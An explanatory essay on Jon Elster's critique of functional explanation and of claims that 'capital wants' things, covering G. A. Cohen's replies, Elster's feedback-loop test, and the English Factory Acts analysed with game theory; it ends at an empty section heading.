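# Elster's critique of functional explanation and the claim that "capital wants" something

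## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Writers on capitalism, Marxists especially, often say that capital needs a reserve of unemployed workers, that capital wants a longer working day, or that schools exist because they turn children into docile workers. These are functional explanations, which use a thing's effects to explain why it exists or persists. From the late 1970s the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argued that most functional explanations in social science explain nothing, because they leave out how the effect helps to produce or sustain its cause. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had built his account of Marx on functional explanation, answered Elster in print several times.

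The three sentences make different claims. The one about unemployment is the easiest to defend. Marx, in *Capital*, called the surplus of workers "a condition of existence of the capitalist mode of production". His reason was that trade ran in cycles of about ten years, and when demand revived, employers had to hire many workers at once without taking them from other industries. He quoted Herman Merivale, a former professor of political economy at Oxford, who imagined the nation shipping off some hundreds of thousands of idle workers during a slump. Merivale thought manufacturers would run short of labour at the first revival, and that replacing the lost adults would take a generation. So far this is only a claim about what industrial expansion depends on. It becomes a claim about why unemployment exists when the speaker adds that it exists because capital benefits from it, and the word "needs"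 makes that addition easy to miss.

"Capital wants a longer working day" goes further than a functional explanation, because it ascribes a desire to capital. In the chapter of *Capital Volume One* on the working day, Marx wrote that capital has "one single life impulse", to create value and absorb as much surplus labour as it can. Surplus labour is the work people do beyond the hours needed to produce their own keep. If six hours cover their keep, a nine-hour day gives the employer three hours of surplus labour and a twelve-hour day gives him six. The claim that capital wants a longer day can loosely summarise what mill owners wanted, but taken literally it credits a mind to a thing that has none. Marx wrote in both ways, sometimes on the same page. He called the capitalist "capital personified", but he also held that a struggle between the capitalist class and the working class decided the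 length of the day.

The sentence about schools explains why schools exist by citing one of their effects, docile workers, and mentions no need or desire. Elster complained in the London Review of Books in 1983 that Marxist sociologists explained schooling, crime and mental illness in this way, often without arguing that the effect had anything to do with why the practice existed.

### Capital and Marx's theory of history

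In everyday speech, capital is the money or equipment a business owns. Marx used the word for value that moves in a particular way. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks for *Capital*, he described it as value that preserves itself through circulation and increases through exchange with living labour. *Capital Volume II* divides the movement into three stages. The capitalist buys materials and labour, the workers produce something worth more than he bought, and he sells it for more money than he spent. A mill owner might spend £1,000 on cotton, wear of machinery and wages, sell the yarn for £1,100, and start again with the larger sum. Money kept in a mattress is not capital in this sense, and neither is a spindle used to spin for the household.

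The word "capital" can still refer to several things in a sentence such as "capital needs shorter hours". Elster distinguished three interests that a state's policy might serve. *Interrogations #9. Functional Explanation*, notes from a seminar by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, lists them: the interest of the individual capitalist in profit; the interest of the capitalist class, which may require curbs on the greed of its members; and the interest of capital as such, which may require the state to keep its distance even from the class. The English Factory Acts show how these interests can conflict. The Act of 1850 limited factory work to an average of ten hours a day. Each mill owner stood to gain by working his own hands longer, and inspectors caught many of them doing it. Yet Marx compared the limit to the guano that farmers spread on exhausted fields, because unlimited hours were wearing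 out the workforce that every owner relied on. In the disputed sentences, "capital" nearly always refers to all the separate movements of money and goods taken together, not to any one firm.

Such sentences rest on a general theory of history, which Marx outlined in a page of the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). The theory divides society into three layers. The productive forces are the tools, machines, raw materials, skill and labour power that people produce with. The relations of production are the economic relations in which people produce, such as those between master and slave, lord and serf, or capitalist and wage worker, and together they make up the economic structure of a society. A superstructure of law and politics rests on that structure. Marx held that the relations of production suit a given stage of the productive forces and for a time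 help them grow. Later the same relations become "fetters" on further growth, an era of social revolution begins, and the superstructure changes along with the economic structure.

A difficulty in this outline brought functional explanation to the centre of the debate. The economic structure is supposed to explain the law, but the law also affects the economy, since an owner's hold on his factory would be weak without courts and police. According to Wolff's *Gerald Allan Cohen* (2011), Cohen accepted this influence and made it part of the explanation. He argued that the legal superstructure exists because it protects the powers that make up the economic structure. He treated the lower layers in the same way, arguing that an economic structure such as capitalism lasts for as long as it is the best one for developing the productive forces. On this reading, Marx's theory of history is a pair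 of very large functional explanations, so an objection to functional explanation in social science is an objection to the theory.

### Three kinds of explanation

Elster divided explanations into causal, intentional and functional. A causal explanation cites an earlier event or condition, as in "the pipe burst because the water in it froze." An intentional explanation cites a result that somebody was aiming at, as in "she took an umbrella because she wanted to stay dry and expected rain." A functional explanation cites a result that nobody need have aimed at, as in "the Arctic fox has thick fur because thick fur keeps it warm."

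Consequences help explain both the umbrella and the fur, but in different ways. For the umbrella, an expected consequence is enough, and the explanation holds even if the day stays dry. The fox had no expectations about its fur, so the warmth itself must have made a difference, and biologists know how it did. In earlier generations, foxes with thicker fur survived the winter more often and left more young, which inherited the fur. A causal path like this, in which a thing's effect helps the thing persist, is a feedback loop. Because a sound functional explanation has causes all the way round the loop, a comment in the notes from Wright's seminar suggests that Elster should have labelled his three kinds of explanation simple causal, causal-intentional and causal-functional.

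Suppose someone claims that a village holds a yearly feast because the feast keeps the neighbours on good terms. The villagers may hold it for that reason, in which case the explanation is intentional. Or villages without a feast may have quarrelled and broken up, while those with one survived and others copied them, which is a feedback loop rather like the fox's. Or people may come for the beer, and the good terms may be a side effect that doesn't explain the feast. The claim is consistent with all three. Elster had no objection in principle to functional explanation, provided its author describes how "the consequences feed back on their cause and contribute to upholding it". He developed this requirement elsewhere into a full set of conditions. His complaint was that social scientists usually point to a benefit without describing any such feedback.

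Non-Marxists also reasoned this way. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* cites both Marx's view that the state serves the interests of the ruling class and the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity. In both cases the purpose belongs to a class or a society, and generally no individual has it as an explicit aim.

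### Individuals and microfoundations

Elster paired his demand for a feedback loop with methodological individualism, the doctrine that social scientists should explain social phenomena by the properties, beliefs, desires and actions of individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the phrase in 1908, but the idea came from his teacher, the sociologist Max Weber. Weber accepted talk of states and companies as if they were persons who make plans and suffer losses. He asked only that sociologists treat these bodies as the outcome of what particular people do, because we can understand an action through its motive and only individuals have motives. The doctrine does not assume that people are selfish, or that we can describe their minds without mentioning the society they grew up in.

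Elster called the opposite view methodological collectivism, which treats classes, capital or the state as prior in explanation to the individuals who compose them. He found both views in Marx, sometimes in the same work.

A methodological individualist asks for microfoundations, an account of how individual actions produce a social pattern. Marx supplied one in his chapter on the reserve of unemployed workers. Between 1849 and 1859 war, railways, factories and mines drew labourers off the land in England, and farm wages rose; in Wiltshire they went from seven shillings a week to eight. The farmers brought in more machinery, and soon there were too many labourers again. This fits the pattern that Elster recommended for social science in general, in which causes shape people's desires and beliefs, these explain what each person does, and the separate actions add up to a result that perhaps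 nobody intended. Each farmer wanted to save on wages and thought a machine would do it, and the surplus of labourers followed. The story doesn't depend on what unemployment later does for employers, so it is a microfoundation for unemployment but not a functional explanation of it. A functional explanation would add that unemployment persists because it holds wages down, and Marx's story doesn't show how low wages would lead back to unemployment.

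Many respectable explanations lack microfoundations. J. W. N. Watkins, a student of Karl Popper, called an explanation "half-way" if it stops short of individuals and "rock-bottom" if it reaches them. He accepted that a half-way explanation, such as one that links inflation with unemployment, can be meaningful and true. Much of the disagreement between Elster and Cohen is about how serious a fault it is to stop half-way.

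### Elster, Cohen and analytical Marxism

Both sides of the dispute were sympathetic to Marx. In the 1950s his critics, chiefly Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek, had used methodological individualism against him. Levine, Sober and Wright, in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, thought it ironic that anyone should now propose it as the way to save what was sound in his work, as Elster did. In the 1983 essay, Elster listed methodological collectivism and functional explanation among Marxism's "three deadly sins" (the third was deducing history from Hegelian logic), but he also praised Marx for showing how individually rational choices can be collectively disastrous. For example, each employer wants low wages for his own workers but high wages for everyone else's, because they are his customers.

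Cohen grew up in a communist family of factory workers in Montreal, trained in analytic philosophy at Oxford, and set out to state Marx's theory of history with the clarity his teachers expected. He, Elster, the economist John Roemer and others formed the school known as Analytical Marxism around this ambition. Its members began to meet in 1979, at first as the Non-Bullshit Marxism Group. They wanted to keep what was true in Marx and defend it by the ordinary standards of philosophy and social science, but they disagreed about what those standards required. Levine, Sober and Wright shared the ambition but rejected methodological individualism. Other Marxists disliked the whole enterprise. Mandel (1989) attacked Elster's reading in *How To Make No Sense of Marx*, and in 2023 Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* described methodological individualism as one of the school's two founding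 dogmas.

Cohen published *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* in 1978, having sketched its use of functional explanation in a 1970 paper. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens*, a book on rationality that also discusses functional explanation, followed in 1979. In 1980 *Political Studies* printed Elster's criticism of Cohen's book together with Cohen's reply. In July 1982 *Theory and Society* published Elster's *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* with five responses, one of them by Cohen. In that article Elster extended his criticism from Cohen to Marxist social science at large, and recommended replacing functional explanation with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Elster's *Making Sense of Marx*, a long examination of everything in Marx that he thought worth keeping or refuting, appeared in 1985. The New York Review of Books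 noted that Elster, Cohen and Roemer were joint editors of the Cambridge series in which the book came out.

One question in the dispute is when an effect may explain its cause. Elster argued that someone must first show the feedback loop from the effect back to the cause, an objection the philosopher Philip Pettit has called the missing-mechanism argument. Cohen thought the explanation could be supported before anyone had found the loop by a consequence law, a law that a thing comes about whenever it would have a certain result.

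The other question is when we can say that a system with no mind has ends or power. Elster accused Marxists of postulating "a purpose without a purposive actor", and he mocked writers such as Michel Foucault and Pierre Bourdieu for finding societies organised for oppression where they could identify no oppressors. The question also applies to markets and states in which AI takes most of the decisions and nobody intends the overall result. Answering one question does not answer the other. Natural selection lets us explain a fox's fur by its warmth, although natural selection has no ends or power. A board of directors, by contrast, can adopt an aim and pursue it through deliberation, without a feedback loop.

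## Elster's test for explaining an institution by its effects

Elster turned his demand for a feedback loop into a test. Suppose someone explains a practice X by its function Y for a group Z. Elster accepted the explanation only if it met five conditions:

- Y is an effect of X.
- Y benefits Z.
- The people who produce X do not intend Y.
- The members of Z do not recognise that X brings them Y.
- Y maintains X by a feedback loop that passes through Z.

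Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, gave an example of a failed explanation, the claim that blood feuds exist because they keep populations at a sustainable level. Here X is the custom of feuding in a valley, Y is a population small enough for the land to feed, and Z is the families who live there. Suppose feuding does keep the population down, so that the survivors eat better, but the killers want only revenge and the families don't notice the link. Every condition is then met except the feedback loop, because nobody has shown how having enough to eat makes the families go on feuding. Perhaps valleys without feuds became overcrowded and starved, and settlers from feuding valleys moved in and brought the custom with them. Evidence for such a history would rescue the explanation, but more evidence that feuds reduce the population would not.

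People easily mistake evidence that a practice has an effect for evidence that the effect sustains the practice. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), the notes from Wright's seminar, a student brought up a cereal advertisement's claim that children who eat breakfast do better at school, and pointed out that social class may account for the difference. Wright replied that even if the finding were sound, it would not be a functional explanation, because it concerns only what breakfast does. A functional explanation would say that children eat breakfast because it improves their marks, and anyone proposing it would have to show how good marks lead children to eat breakfast. Wright added that Elster was willing to grant that the effect is real.

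Elster also invented a case in which the feedback loop is complete. A regime lets the ablest people of the exploited class rise into the ruling class, and their ability makes the regime prosper. Because it prospers, its subjects see it as legitimate, so they want to better themselves and lose interest in revolt. Prosperity also creates more openings for them to rise into. Their ambition and these openings together increase social mobility. Each step in the loop is an ordinary cause. Those who rise are thinking of their own careers, and the rulers need not understand why they are secure.

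### Three theses of rising strength

In his 1982 article, Elster separated three theses about unnoticed benefits. A 2012 philosophy blog post on the article, *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster*, lists them in order of strength.

The weak thesis is that institutions and patterns of behaviour often have consequences that benefit "some dominant economic or political structure", are "unintended by the actors", and are "not recognized by the beneficiaries as owing to that behavior". The last condition requires only that the beneficiaries not know that the behaviour causes the benefit. An employer who knows his workers are docile, and is glad of it, still meets this condition as long as he doesn't know that their schooling made them docile.

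Elster traced this thesis to Bernard Mandeville, the early eighteenth-century satirist who argued that private vices such as vanity and luxury give employment to the poor. The thesis is harmless because it does not claim that an institution exists because of its effects. If the shops in a town close early on Wednesdays, the cinema may fill every Wednesday afternoon, and its owner may never work out why. Anyone can accept this without supposing that the shops close for the sake of the cinema.

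The main thesis is that such benefits, which sociologists call latent functions, explain the institutions that produce them. This is the step from "early closing fills the cinema" to "early closing exists because it fills the cinema". The step can be correct, and the feedback condition is meant to identify the cases where it is.

The strong thesis is that every institution has a latent function that explains it. If that were true, no benefit could be an accident, and a sociologist who found that crime gave politicians scapegoats would already know why crime existed and have no reason to look for a feedback loop. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster complained that Marxists seemed to assume something similar, that everything in capitalist society serves capitalism and survives for that reason. He thought they had forgotten that societies can produce patterns "that lead to their own destruction".

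Marx wrote in 1866 that trade unions, besides fighting over wages and hours, were unknowingly becoming centres from which the working class could abolish wage labour. Defenders of the strong thesis would have to show that unions survive because they help sustain capitalism. Few Marxists would accept the thesis stated so baldly. Elster called it only an implicit idea, which he inferred from how Marxists wrote about education, bureaucracy and many other subjects.

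### What biologists have and sociologists lack

Biologists often explain why a trait exists by its benefits, and Elster accepted this. He objected to sociologists explaining institutions the same way because "there is no sociological analogy to the theory of natural selection".

The feedback loop that produced the Arctic fox's fur works in the same general way for any inherited trait that varies. A biologist who finds that a complex trait helps an animal survive therefore has good reason to expect such a loop before she has traced it in that species. She may be wrong, because some traits are by-products. Blood is red because of the chemistry that carries oxygen, for example, so we need not look for an advantage in the colour. But she starts with a well-tested theory of how benefits come to explain traits.

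A sociologist who finds that schools benefit employers has no theory like natural selection to explain how that benefit keeps schools in existence. Schools do not have offspring that inherit their effect on pupils, and a town may open a new school for reasons unrelated to what the last one did for employers. The sociologist therefore has to find the feedback loop in each case. This is why Elster's test explicitly requires such a loop, which biologists can usually take for granted.

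The blogger objected that memes, as described by Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett, supply the missing analogy. Memes are ideas or habits that people copy from one another and that compete for a place in people's minds. But a meme spreads because people find it easy to remember or attractive to repeat, and a habit can be both without benefiting the ruling class. To explain the habit by its benefit to employers, one would still have to show that people copy it more where employers gain more from it.

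Elster's wording was too sweeping as well. According to the seminar notes, in the same 1982 article he accepts functional explanation where competition between firms works like natural selection, because unprofitable firms go under. In 1983 he again allowed it wherever a mechanism backed it, and in 2007 he wrote that, "with very few exceptions", social scientists cannot rely on it. The 2007 version is more defensible because it allows functional explanation in principle and puts the burden of proof on whoever cites the benefit.

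### Schools and divided workers

Two favourite Marxist examples fail Elster's test at different points. In one, X is schooling, Y is a docile workforce, and Z is employers. In the other, X is hostility between workers of different races or religions, Y is their weak bargaining position, and Z is again employers.

| Condition | Schools exist to make docile workers | Employers divide workers by race or religion |
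|---|---|---|
| Y is an effect of X | Plausible, though schools also teach future strikers to read | Yes, where the hostility keeps workers from combining |
| Y benefits Z | Yes | Usually, unless the division splits employers too |
| Producers of X do not intend Y | True of most teachers, false of any founder who wanted obedient workers | **Fails**: employers stir up hostility in order to weaken the workers |
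| Z does not recognise the link | Doubtful | **Fails**: employers know what they gain |
| Y maintains X through Z | **Fails**: nobody has shown how docile workers keep schools open | Holds only through the employers' own plan |

Without a feedback loop, the claim about schools leaves their existence unexplained. Schools may survive because parents want their children to read or because governments want loyal citizens, and employers may benefit only by luck. A defender of the claim would have to show, for instance, that employers with docile workers fund schools and withdraw the money when pupils turn unruly. The claim about employers who set out to divide their workers also fails the test, but it can be a good intentional explanation. Historians can look for evidence of that intention in letters, hiring records and the ownership of newspapers.

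A divided workforce benefits an employer, and game theory gives one reason. Suppose that one worker using an owner's machines produces £6 of goods a day, that two workers produce £9, and that neither the owner nor the workers can produce anything without the other side. One method of sharing the proceeds, the Shapley value, pays each person the average of what he adds over all the orders in which the three could come together. The owner adds nothing if he arrives first, £6 if he arrives second and £9 if he arrives last, so his share is £5 and each worker gets £2. If the two workers bargain as one, each side gets £4.50, so the owner gains 50 pence when they bargain separately. Elster thought the Shapley value was the natural tool for analysing the subject, though he warned that it doesn't explain the bargaining that would lead people to share the proceeds this way. But the owner's gain, however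 large in a real factory, wouldn't explain why the workers were divided.

Elster borrowed a distinction from the German sociologist Georg Simmel to separate gaining from a quarrel from causing it. In *divide et impera* (divide and rule), a party causes a quarrel and gains from it. In *tertius gaudens* (the rejoicing third), a bystander gains from a quarrel that he did nothing to start. Police who set two gangs against each other are practising divide and rule, while police who make easy arrests after the gangs fall out by themselves are the rejoicing third. Elster charged that Marxists see the gain and assume that it explains the quarrel.

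He found both accounts in a single passage by Marx. In an 1870 letter, Marx wrote that the ordinary English worker hated the Irish worker as a competitor who lowered his standard of life, and saw himself, by comparison, as a member of the ruling nation. He added that this hostility was "artificially kept alive and intensified by the press, the pulpit, the comic papers". Elster thought the account of the worker's feelings was more plausible, and held that ruling classes can exploit prejudices but cannot create them. A man whom others dominate can ease his humiliation by drawing the main line in society below himself, without a newspaper teaching him to do so.

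This answers a claim about where the hostility came from. The second half of Marx's passage is about why it lasted, and newspapers might well prolong a hostility they had not started. Settling that would require knowing whether hostility faded in towns where the press and the clergy left the subject alone. Elster offered no such evidence, and neither did Marx in the passage. If Marx was right about the press, the explanation is still intentional to the extent that the editors served their class on purpose.

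In the London Review of Books, Elster also questioned whether the employers benefit at all. Divisions of language, religion or region do not always divide only the working class. Workers and capitalists in an outlying region sometimes join forces against workers and capitalists at the centre. Such a division weakens the working class, but it also splits the capitalists, so one would have to show that the capitalists gain on balance.

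### Short-term and long-term interests

Elster objected more sharply to how Marxists defended such claims when the facts seemed to go against them. On their account, a government that cuts taxes on profits serves capital's interests today. One that raises them to pay for pensions serves capital's interests in the long run, despite the immediate cost, because pensions keep workers contented. Elster described this reasoning as "Heads I win, tails you lose". If the speaker can choose the time span afterwards, no policy counts against the claim that the state serves capital, so the claim cannot explain why a government cut taxes rather than raising them.

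The theory also leaves open who benefits. In the 1982 article Elster complained that a Marxist can measure any act of the state against any of the three interests he had distinguished, from the single owner's profit to the good of capital as such, and that this protects the theory from refutation. With two time spans and three beneficiaries, a policy can count as useful in six ways. Marx had argued in a similar way in 1852 about France, where the propertied class was losing its parliament to Louis Bonaparte. He claimed that the class had to give up its political power to keep its social power: "in order to save its purse, it must forfeit the crown". On that reasoning, the state serves the capitalists whether it obeys them or pushes them aside.

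A Marxist can repair this fault by naming the beneficiary and the time span before looking at the historical record. For example, they could claim that a parliament will shorten the working day only where overwork has begun to shrink the supply of healthy workers, and that profits will recover within twenty years. Historians could find that claim false. The charge therefore applies to a habit of argument that a careful functionalist can avoid.

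Elster had a second objection, which applies even when the time span is fixed. A feedback loop works only on effects that have already occurred. If a state survives because of what it does for capitalists, a policy that harms them now should weaken or change the state before the later benefits arrive. He argued that only a being with intentions is capable of "taking one step backwards in order to take two steps forwards". Natural selection has the same limit, since it adapts a species to its present surroundings and not to those of a thousand years from now. A Marxist who says that the state sacrifices capital's present interests for its future ones must therefore hold that somebody planned the sacrifice, and Elster thought that Marxists had no evidence of such a planner.

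Elster's objection to appeals to long-term interests is strong when a policy's effects quickly feed back into its survival, and weaker when this feedback is slow. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it has favoured oaks, which grow for decades before dropping an acorn, because what counts is the number of offspring over the tree's whole life. Institutions could work similarly. If states fall only through bankruptcy or conquest, once in several generations, a policy that costs employers money for ten years and repays them for fifty might survive through its effects. Elster's reasoning holds where employers can bring down a government at the next election or move their money abroad next week. Anyone who appeals to long-term interests therefore has to describe the feedback to show which situation applies.

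### Benefits that people recognise

Elster's test excludes any practice whose beneficiaries know what it does for them. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, he doubted that people tip because customers can monitor waiters more efficiently than the owner can. Suppose, though, that a woman takes over a restaurant where customers already tip, finds after a few months that she no longer needs a floor manager, and therefore rejects a plan to replace tips with a service charge. She did not start the custom, but its benefit to her now helps to sustain it. How this happens is clear, yet the case fails Elster's test because she recognises that tipping produces the benefit.

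Elster would call the explanation intentional once the restaurant owner acts on what she has noticed. Arthur Stinchcombe, whom Wright's students were reading alongside Elster, instead treated explanations by people's wants as a kind of functional explanation. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* uses George W. Bush's re-election in 2004 as an example. Stinchcombe could say that Bush won because his policies on war and taxes had effects that his supporters favoured. Elster would call the explanation intentional, since voters acted on the effects they expected. The distinction between expected and actual effects is worth keeping, but the restaurant owner's case involves both, since she expects tipping to keep having the effects it has already had.

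People can also learn of an institution's benefit without this changing why it persists. Suppose a yearly feast keeps the peace between neighbours, and villages without one break up. An anthropologist tells the villagers about this benefit, but they keep coming for the beer. Under Elster's conditions, the functional explanation stops applying once the villagers learn of the benefit, which seems odd because the feast still persists for the same reason as before.

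The conditions about intention and recognition separate functional explanations from intentional ones, which Elster needed to do because he thought Marxists slid between the two. They also pick out the unnoticed benefits that had interested sociologists since Mandeville. Unlike the feedback condition, they do not separate good explanations from bad ones. If a Marxist's example fails only because employers know what they gain, the explanation no longer counts as functional, but it is still an explanation, which now depends on what particular employers knew and did.

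Elster later relaxed the feedback condition too, though only in principle, in reply to Cohen, who held that a functional explanation can be sound before anyone has found any of the mechanism. In the social mobility example, an investigator might know that mobility brings prosperity, and that prosperity brings legitimacy and new openings, without knowing how these lead people to rise. Elster granted that she would have a better functional explanation than someone who knew only about the prosperity, and that demanding the whole loop was "excessively purist". In practice, he still thought that searching for the whole loop was the only viable research strategy.

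## Elster's objection to treating capital as an agent, and the replies

Elster also objects to Marxist explanations that attribute purposes to capital, and supplying a feedback loop does not answer this objection. Suppose a historian showed that English districts with laws shortening the working day had healthier workers and earned more, and that for this reason they kept the laws and their neighbours copied them. She would have explained why the laws lasted by their effect on employers' profits. She still could not say that capital wanted the laws, because only the people involved want anything.

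### A goal with no subject

In his London Review of Books essay, Elster traced the fault to Hegel, the German philosopher who saw history as humanity's gradual realisation of itself. He thought that Hegel and Marx both described history as "a process that had goal but no subject", which he called a half-way house between religious and secular theories. In a fully religious theory, events can have a purpose because God has one. In a fully secular theory, only people and perhaps some animals have purposes, and history moves in a direction only if causes happen to push it that way. Elster thought it was incoherent to keep the purpose without God, and also dangerous, because later rulers had sacrificed living people in the name of historical necessity.

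In an essay in *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer 1986), a collection by members of the school, Elster found the same fault in Marx's politics. Marx had written that when French workers opposed the bourgeoisie, the class of property owners, in 1793 and 1794, they only helped it achieve its own aims. In the revolution of 1848 he expected something similar in Germany, where the bourgeoisie would overthrow feudal rule with the workers' help and the workers would then turn on the bourgeoisie. As editor of a Cologne newspaper, he urged the property owners on and said little about the workers' own demands. The property owners held back because they could see as well as Marx could that the workers might later turn on them. Marx complained that the English and French revolutions had reflected "the needs of the world at that time", whereas the German one was provincial, but those needs gave a merchant in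 Cologne no reason to risk his property.

Nielsen (1993), in *What is Alive and What is Dead in Marx and Marxism*, thought that Elster had misread the theory behind such remarks. He argued that Marx inherited Hegel's vocabulary but gave history no meaning or end, and claimed only that societies would predictably change in a certain direction, which historians can check against the evidence. The distinction is sound, because a process can have a direction without having a goal, as a river does. "Socialism will replace capitalism" can be a forecast of the same kind as "this water will reach the sea", though Nielsen allowed that it might be false. His reply protects the theory of history as long as its defenders state it as a forecast. It doesn't excuse Marx's judgment in 1848, when he seems to have relied on the direction of history to supply motives that the German property owners lacked.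 It also doesn't help anyone who explains a person's actions by the needs of history or of capital.

### Capital before competition

Elster's first example of methodological collectivism was Marx's idea of "capital in general". In his notebooks, Marx tried to work out what every capital has in common, as value that grows through the purchase of labour, before considering competition between many capitals. Elster objected that this made competition between firms logically secondary.

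Describing capital before competition does no harm as an order of presentation, just as a book on chess can describe the pieces before it describes a game. Marx sometimes meant more than that. In the chapter on the working day he wrote that "free competition brings out the inherent laws of capitalist production" and imposes them on each capitalist from outside. On this view the nature of capital already determines what firms must do, and competition only makes them do it. Elster wrote that capital is "only shorthand for the many individual capitalists", and he wanted to explain the laws by the situation and choices of those capitalists.

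One can test whether overwork follows from the nature of capital or from competition by imagining that one person owned every mill in England. *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement* (Ertürk 2019) points out that a landlord with property claims over his workers had a selfish reason to protect their health, because harm to them was a loss to him. The owner of every mill would have the same reason once recruits from the countryside ran short, and he would limit hours without any Act of Parliament. The owner of one mill among a thousand keeps everything that the extra hours produce but bears only a small part of the loss when a worker breaks down at thirty, since that worker might have spent the next ten years in any of the other mills. The ruinous overwork that Marx described therefore depends on there being many competing owners, and one could not deduce it from the nature of a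 single capital. A defender of Marx can answer that the sole owner would still want surplus labour. That is true, but the desire would be the owner's, so there would be no need to ascribe it to capital.

### The Factory Acts

Marx's longest discussion of the conflict between capital's interest and the capitalists' conduct concerns the Factory Acts, and Elster's complaint is easiest to judge there. Parliament passed a first law in 1802 to protect pauper children apprenticed in cotton mills, and wider Acts followed from 1819. The early ones achieved little, and Marx remarked that Parliament "was shrewd enough not to vote a penny for their carrying out". The Act of 1833 created factory inspectors, but they often had to bring their cases before magistrates who owned factories themselves. Parliament enacted the ten-hour day in 1847 and amended the law in the 1850s. Mill owners had opposed the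 Acts as an attack on freedom of contract, but by the middle of the century most were coming to accept them.

In explaining why this happened, Marx argued that overwork was exhausting the workforce, which was the point of his comparison with guano. As evidence he cited repeated epidemics and the falling height of army recruits on the Continent. The faster a machine wears out, he argued, the more of its value the owner must replace each day, and the same is true of workers. Capital's own interest therefore pointed towards a normal working day. But he also held that no capitalist acted on this interest. An employer, he wrote, worried about the ruin of the human race about as much as he worried that the earth might fall into the sun. Marx argued that the struggle between the classes, which he called a "protracted civil war", limited the day.

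According to Nielsen, Elster complained in *Making Sense of Marx* that Marx sometimes gives capital a will of its own, and that the factory laws then arrive as if by magic to meet its needs. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats Marx's first point as the cause of the laws, but not against his second point, which is about people fighting for shorter hours and others resisting them. Elster's more general reason for distrusting explanations by need was that many of capital's needs go unmet, so a need alone cannot ensure that it is met.

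Historians have offered several explanations that do name the people responsible. One is pressure from cotton workers, who were becoming better organised in the 1830s, when the laws began to have some effect. This fits Marx's description of a "civil war". But the workers who pressed for a law did not always act for their whole class. Ertürk cites some economists who argue that adult spinners wanted Parliament to restrict child labour because this would raise their own wages.

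A second explanation gives some employers the leading role. Marvel and Lawrence, also in Ertürk's survey, argued that the Acts worked as a cartel for the owners of large cotton mills. If every mill had to close earlier, output would fall and prices would rise, and government inspectors would enforce the limits, which is hard for a private cartel to do. Those owners would then have supported the law for profit, at the expense of smaller rivals.

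The people who ran the state may also have had aims of their own. In the essay that Roemer collected, Elster argued that the independence of the state under capitalism was "quite substantial and non-derivative". His evidence was Marx's own journalism on England. Landowners controlled the government there, and the manufacturers preferred to leave them in office because workers would have fought harder if they faced a single enemy instead of two, capital and government. The landowners knew this and could pursue their own interests as long as industry stayed prosperous enough to tax and they did not provoke the manufacturers into taking power. The ten-hour law fits this account well. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept up the price of the landowners' grain, and Marx reported that Tories thirsting for revenge on the manufacturers helped pass the ten-hour bill a year later.

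Marx mocked the idea that the state is the real owner of all property because it has the power to expropriate it, saying that one might as well claim his watchdog owned his house. Elster reversed the comparison, arguing that to say the state must be a capitalist state because it lives off capitalist industry is like saying that the goose that lays the golden eggs is the master of the farmer who keeps it alive.

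These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If the cartel explanation is right, the owners of large mills should have lobbied for the bill, and cloth prices should have risen afterwards. If the landowners' resentment mattered most, votes in Parliament should have divided by the source of members' incomes. None of the explanations includes capital's need for healthy workers as a motive. Douglass Booth nonetheless argued that the Acts solved a problem that all the mill owners shared, and Ertürk agrees. If they are right, the shared benefit may help explain why owners came to accept the law, though not who got it passed.

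### Why capital's interest may move no capitalist

John Stuart Mill described the owners' shared problem in 1832, writing about child labour. He observed that everybody may gain if everybody follows a rule, but nobody gains by following it "unless he has some assurance that others will do so too". Elster's employers, who each want low wages for their own workers and high wages for their customers, face the same problem. The table gives the profits of two firms, with firm A's first.

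| | B pays high wages | B pays low wages |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays high wages** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A pays low wages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

These numbers follow if each firm starts with a profit of 2, paying high wages costs a firm 3, and each firm's better-paid workers add 2 to both firms' profits. If only A pays high wages, A ends with 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 and B ends with 2 + 2 = 4. If both pay high wages, each ends with 2 − 3 + 2 + 2 = 3.

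If B pays high wages, A earns 4 by paying low wages and 3 by paying high ones. If B pays low wages, A earns 2 by paying low wages and 1 by paying high ones. A therefore earns more by paying low wages whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both firms pay low wages and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both paid high wages. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of sensible individual choices that leave everyone worse off.

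If "capital" means the two firms together, its profit is 6 when both pay high wages, 5 when one does and 4 when neither does. Capital would therefore gain from high wages, but the two capitalists both pay low wages, which is the worst result for capital. A writer who predicted wages from capital's interest would wrongly expect high wages.

The starting assumption is questionable. It says that whenever one firm pays 3 in extra wages, the two firms' combined profits rise by 4 before subtracting that cost, but workers cannot spend more than they receive. The difference has to come from something else. Owners with full order books might invest more, or better-fed workers might produce more. Otherwise, employers have no shared interest in high wages, and the claim that capital needs them is wrong from the start. The Factory Acts are a better example in this respect, since one can see why every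 owner would gain from a healthier workforce.

Ertürk uses a table with the same structure for the mill owners, who can comply with the Acts or defy them, and then adds a penalty for defiance. With the numbers above, an owner gains 1 by defying the law whatever the other owner does, so he will comply only if the penalty times his chance of suffering it exceeds 1. A fine of 4 with a one-in-five chance costs him 0.8 on average, so he keeps his mill running late. If the chance rises to one in two, the average cost is 2, and he closes on time. Inspectors had to plead their cases before magistrates who owned mills, so they could not make the chance very high.

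Ertürk argues that organised workers could make up for the weakness of the state because they had the power to penalise employers who cheated. In his version with many owners, each does better by cheating until enough of the others comply, after which each does better by complying too. A heavier or more certain penalty lowers the number needed to reach that tipping point. Ertürk thinks this was part of Marx's reason for holding that employers had a selfish interest in letting the working class develop. The model shows how the Acts could have come to enforce themselves, but showing that they did would require evidence that owners obeyed more in towns where workers were better organised.

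### Game theory in place of capital's needs

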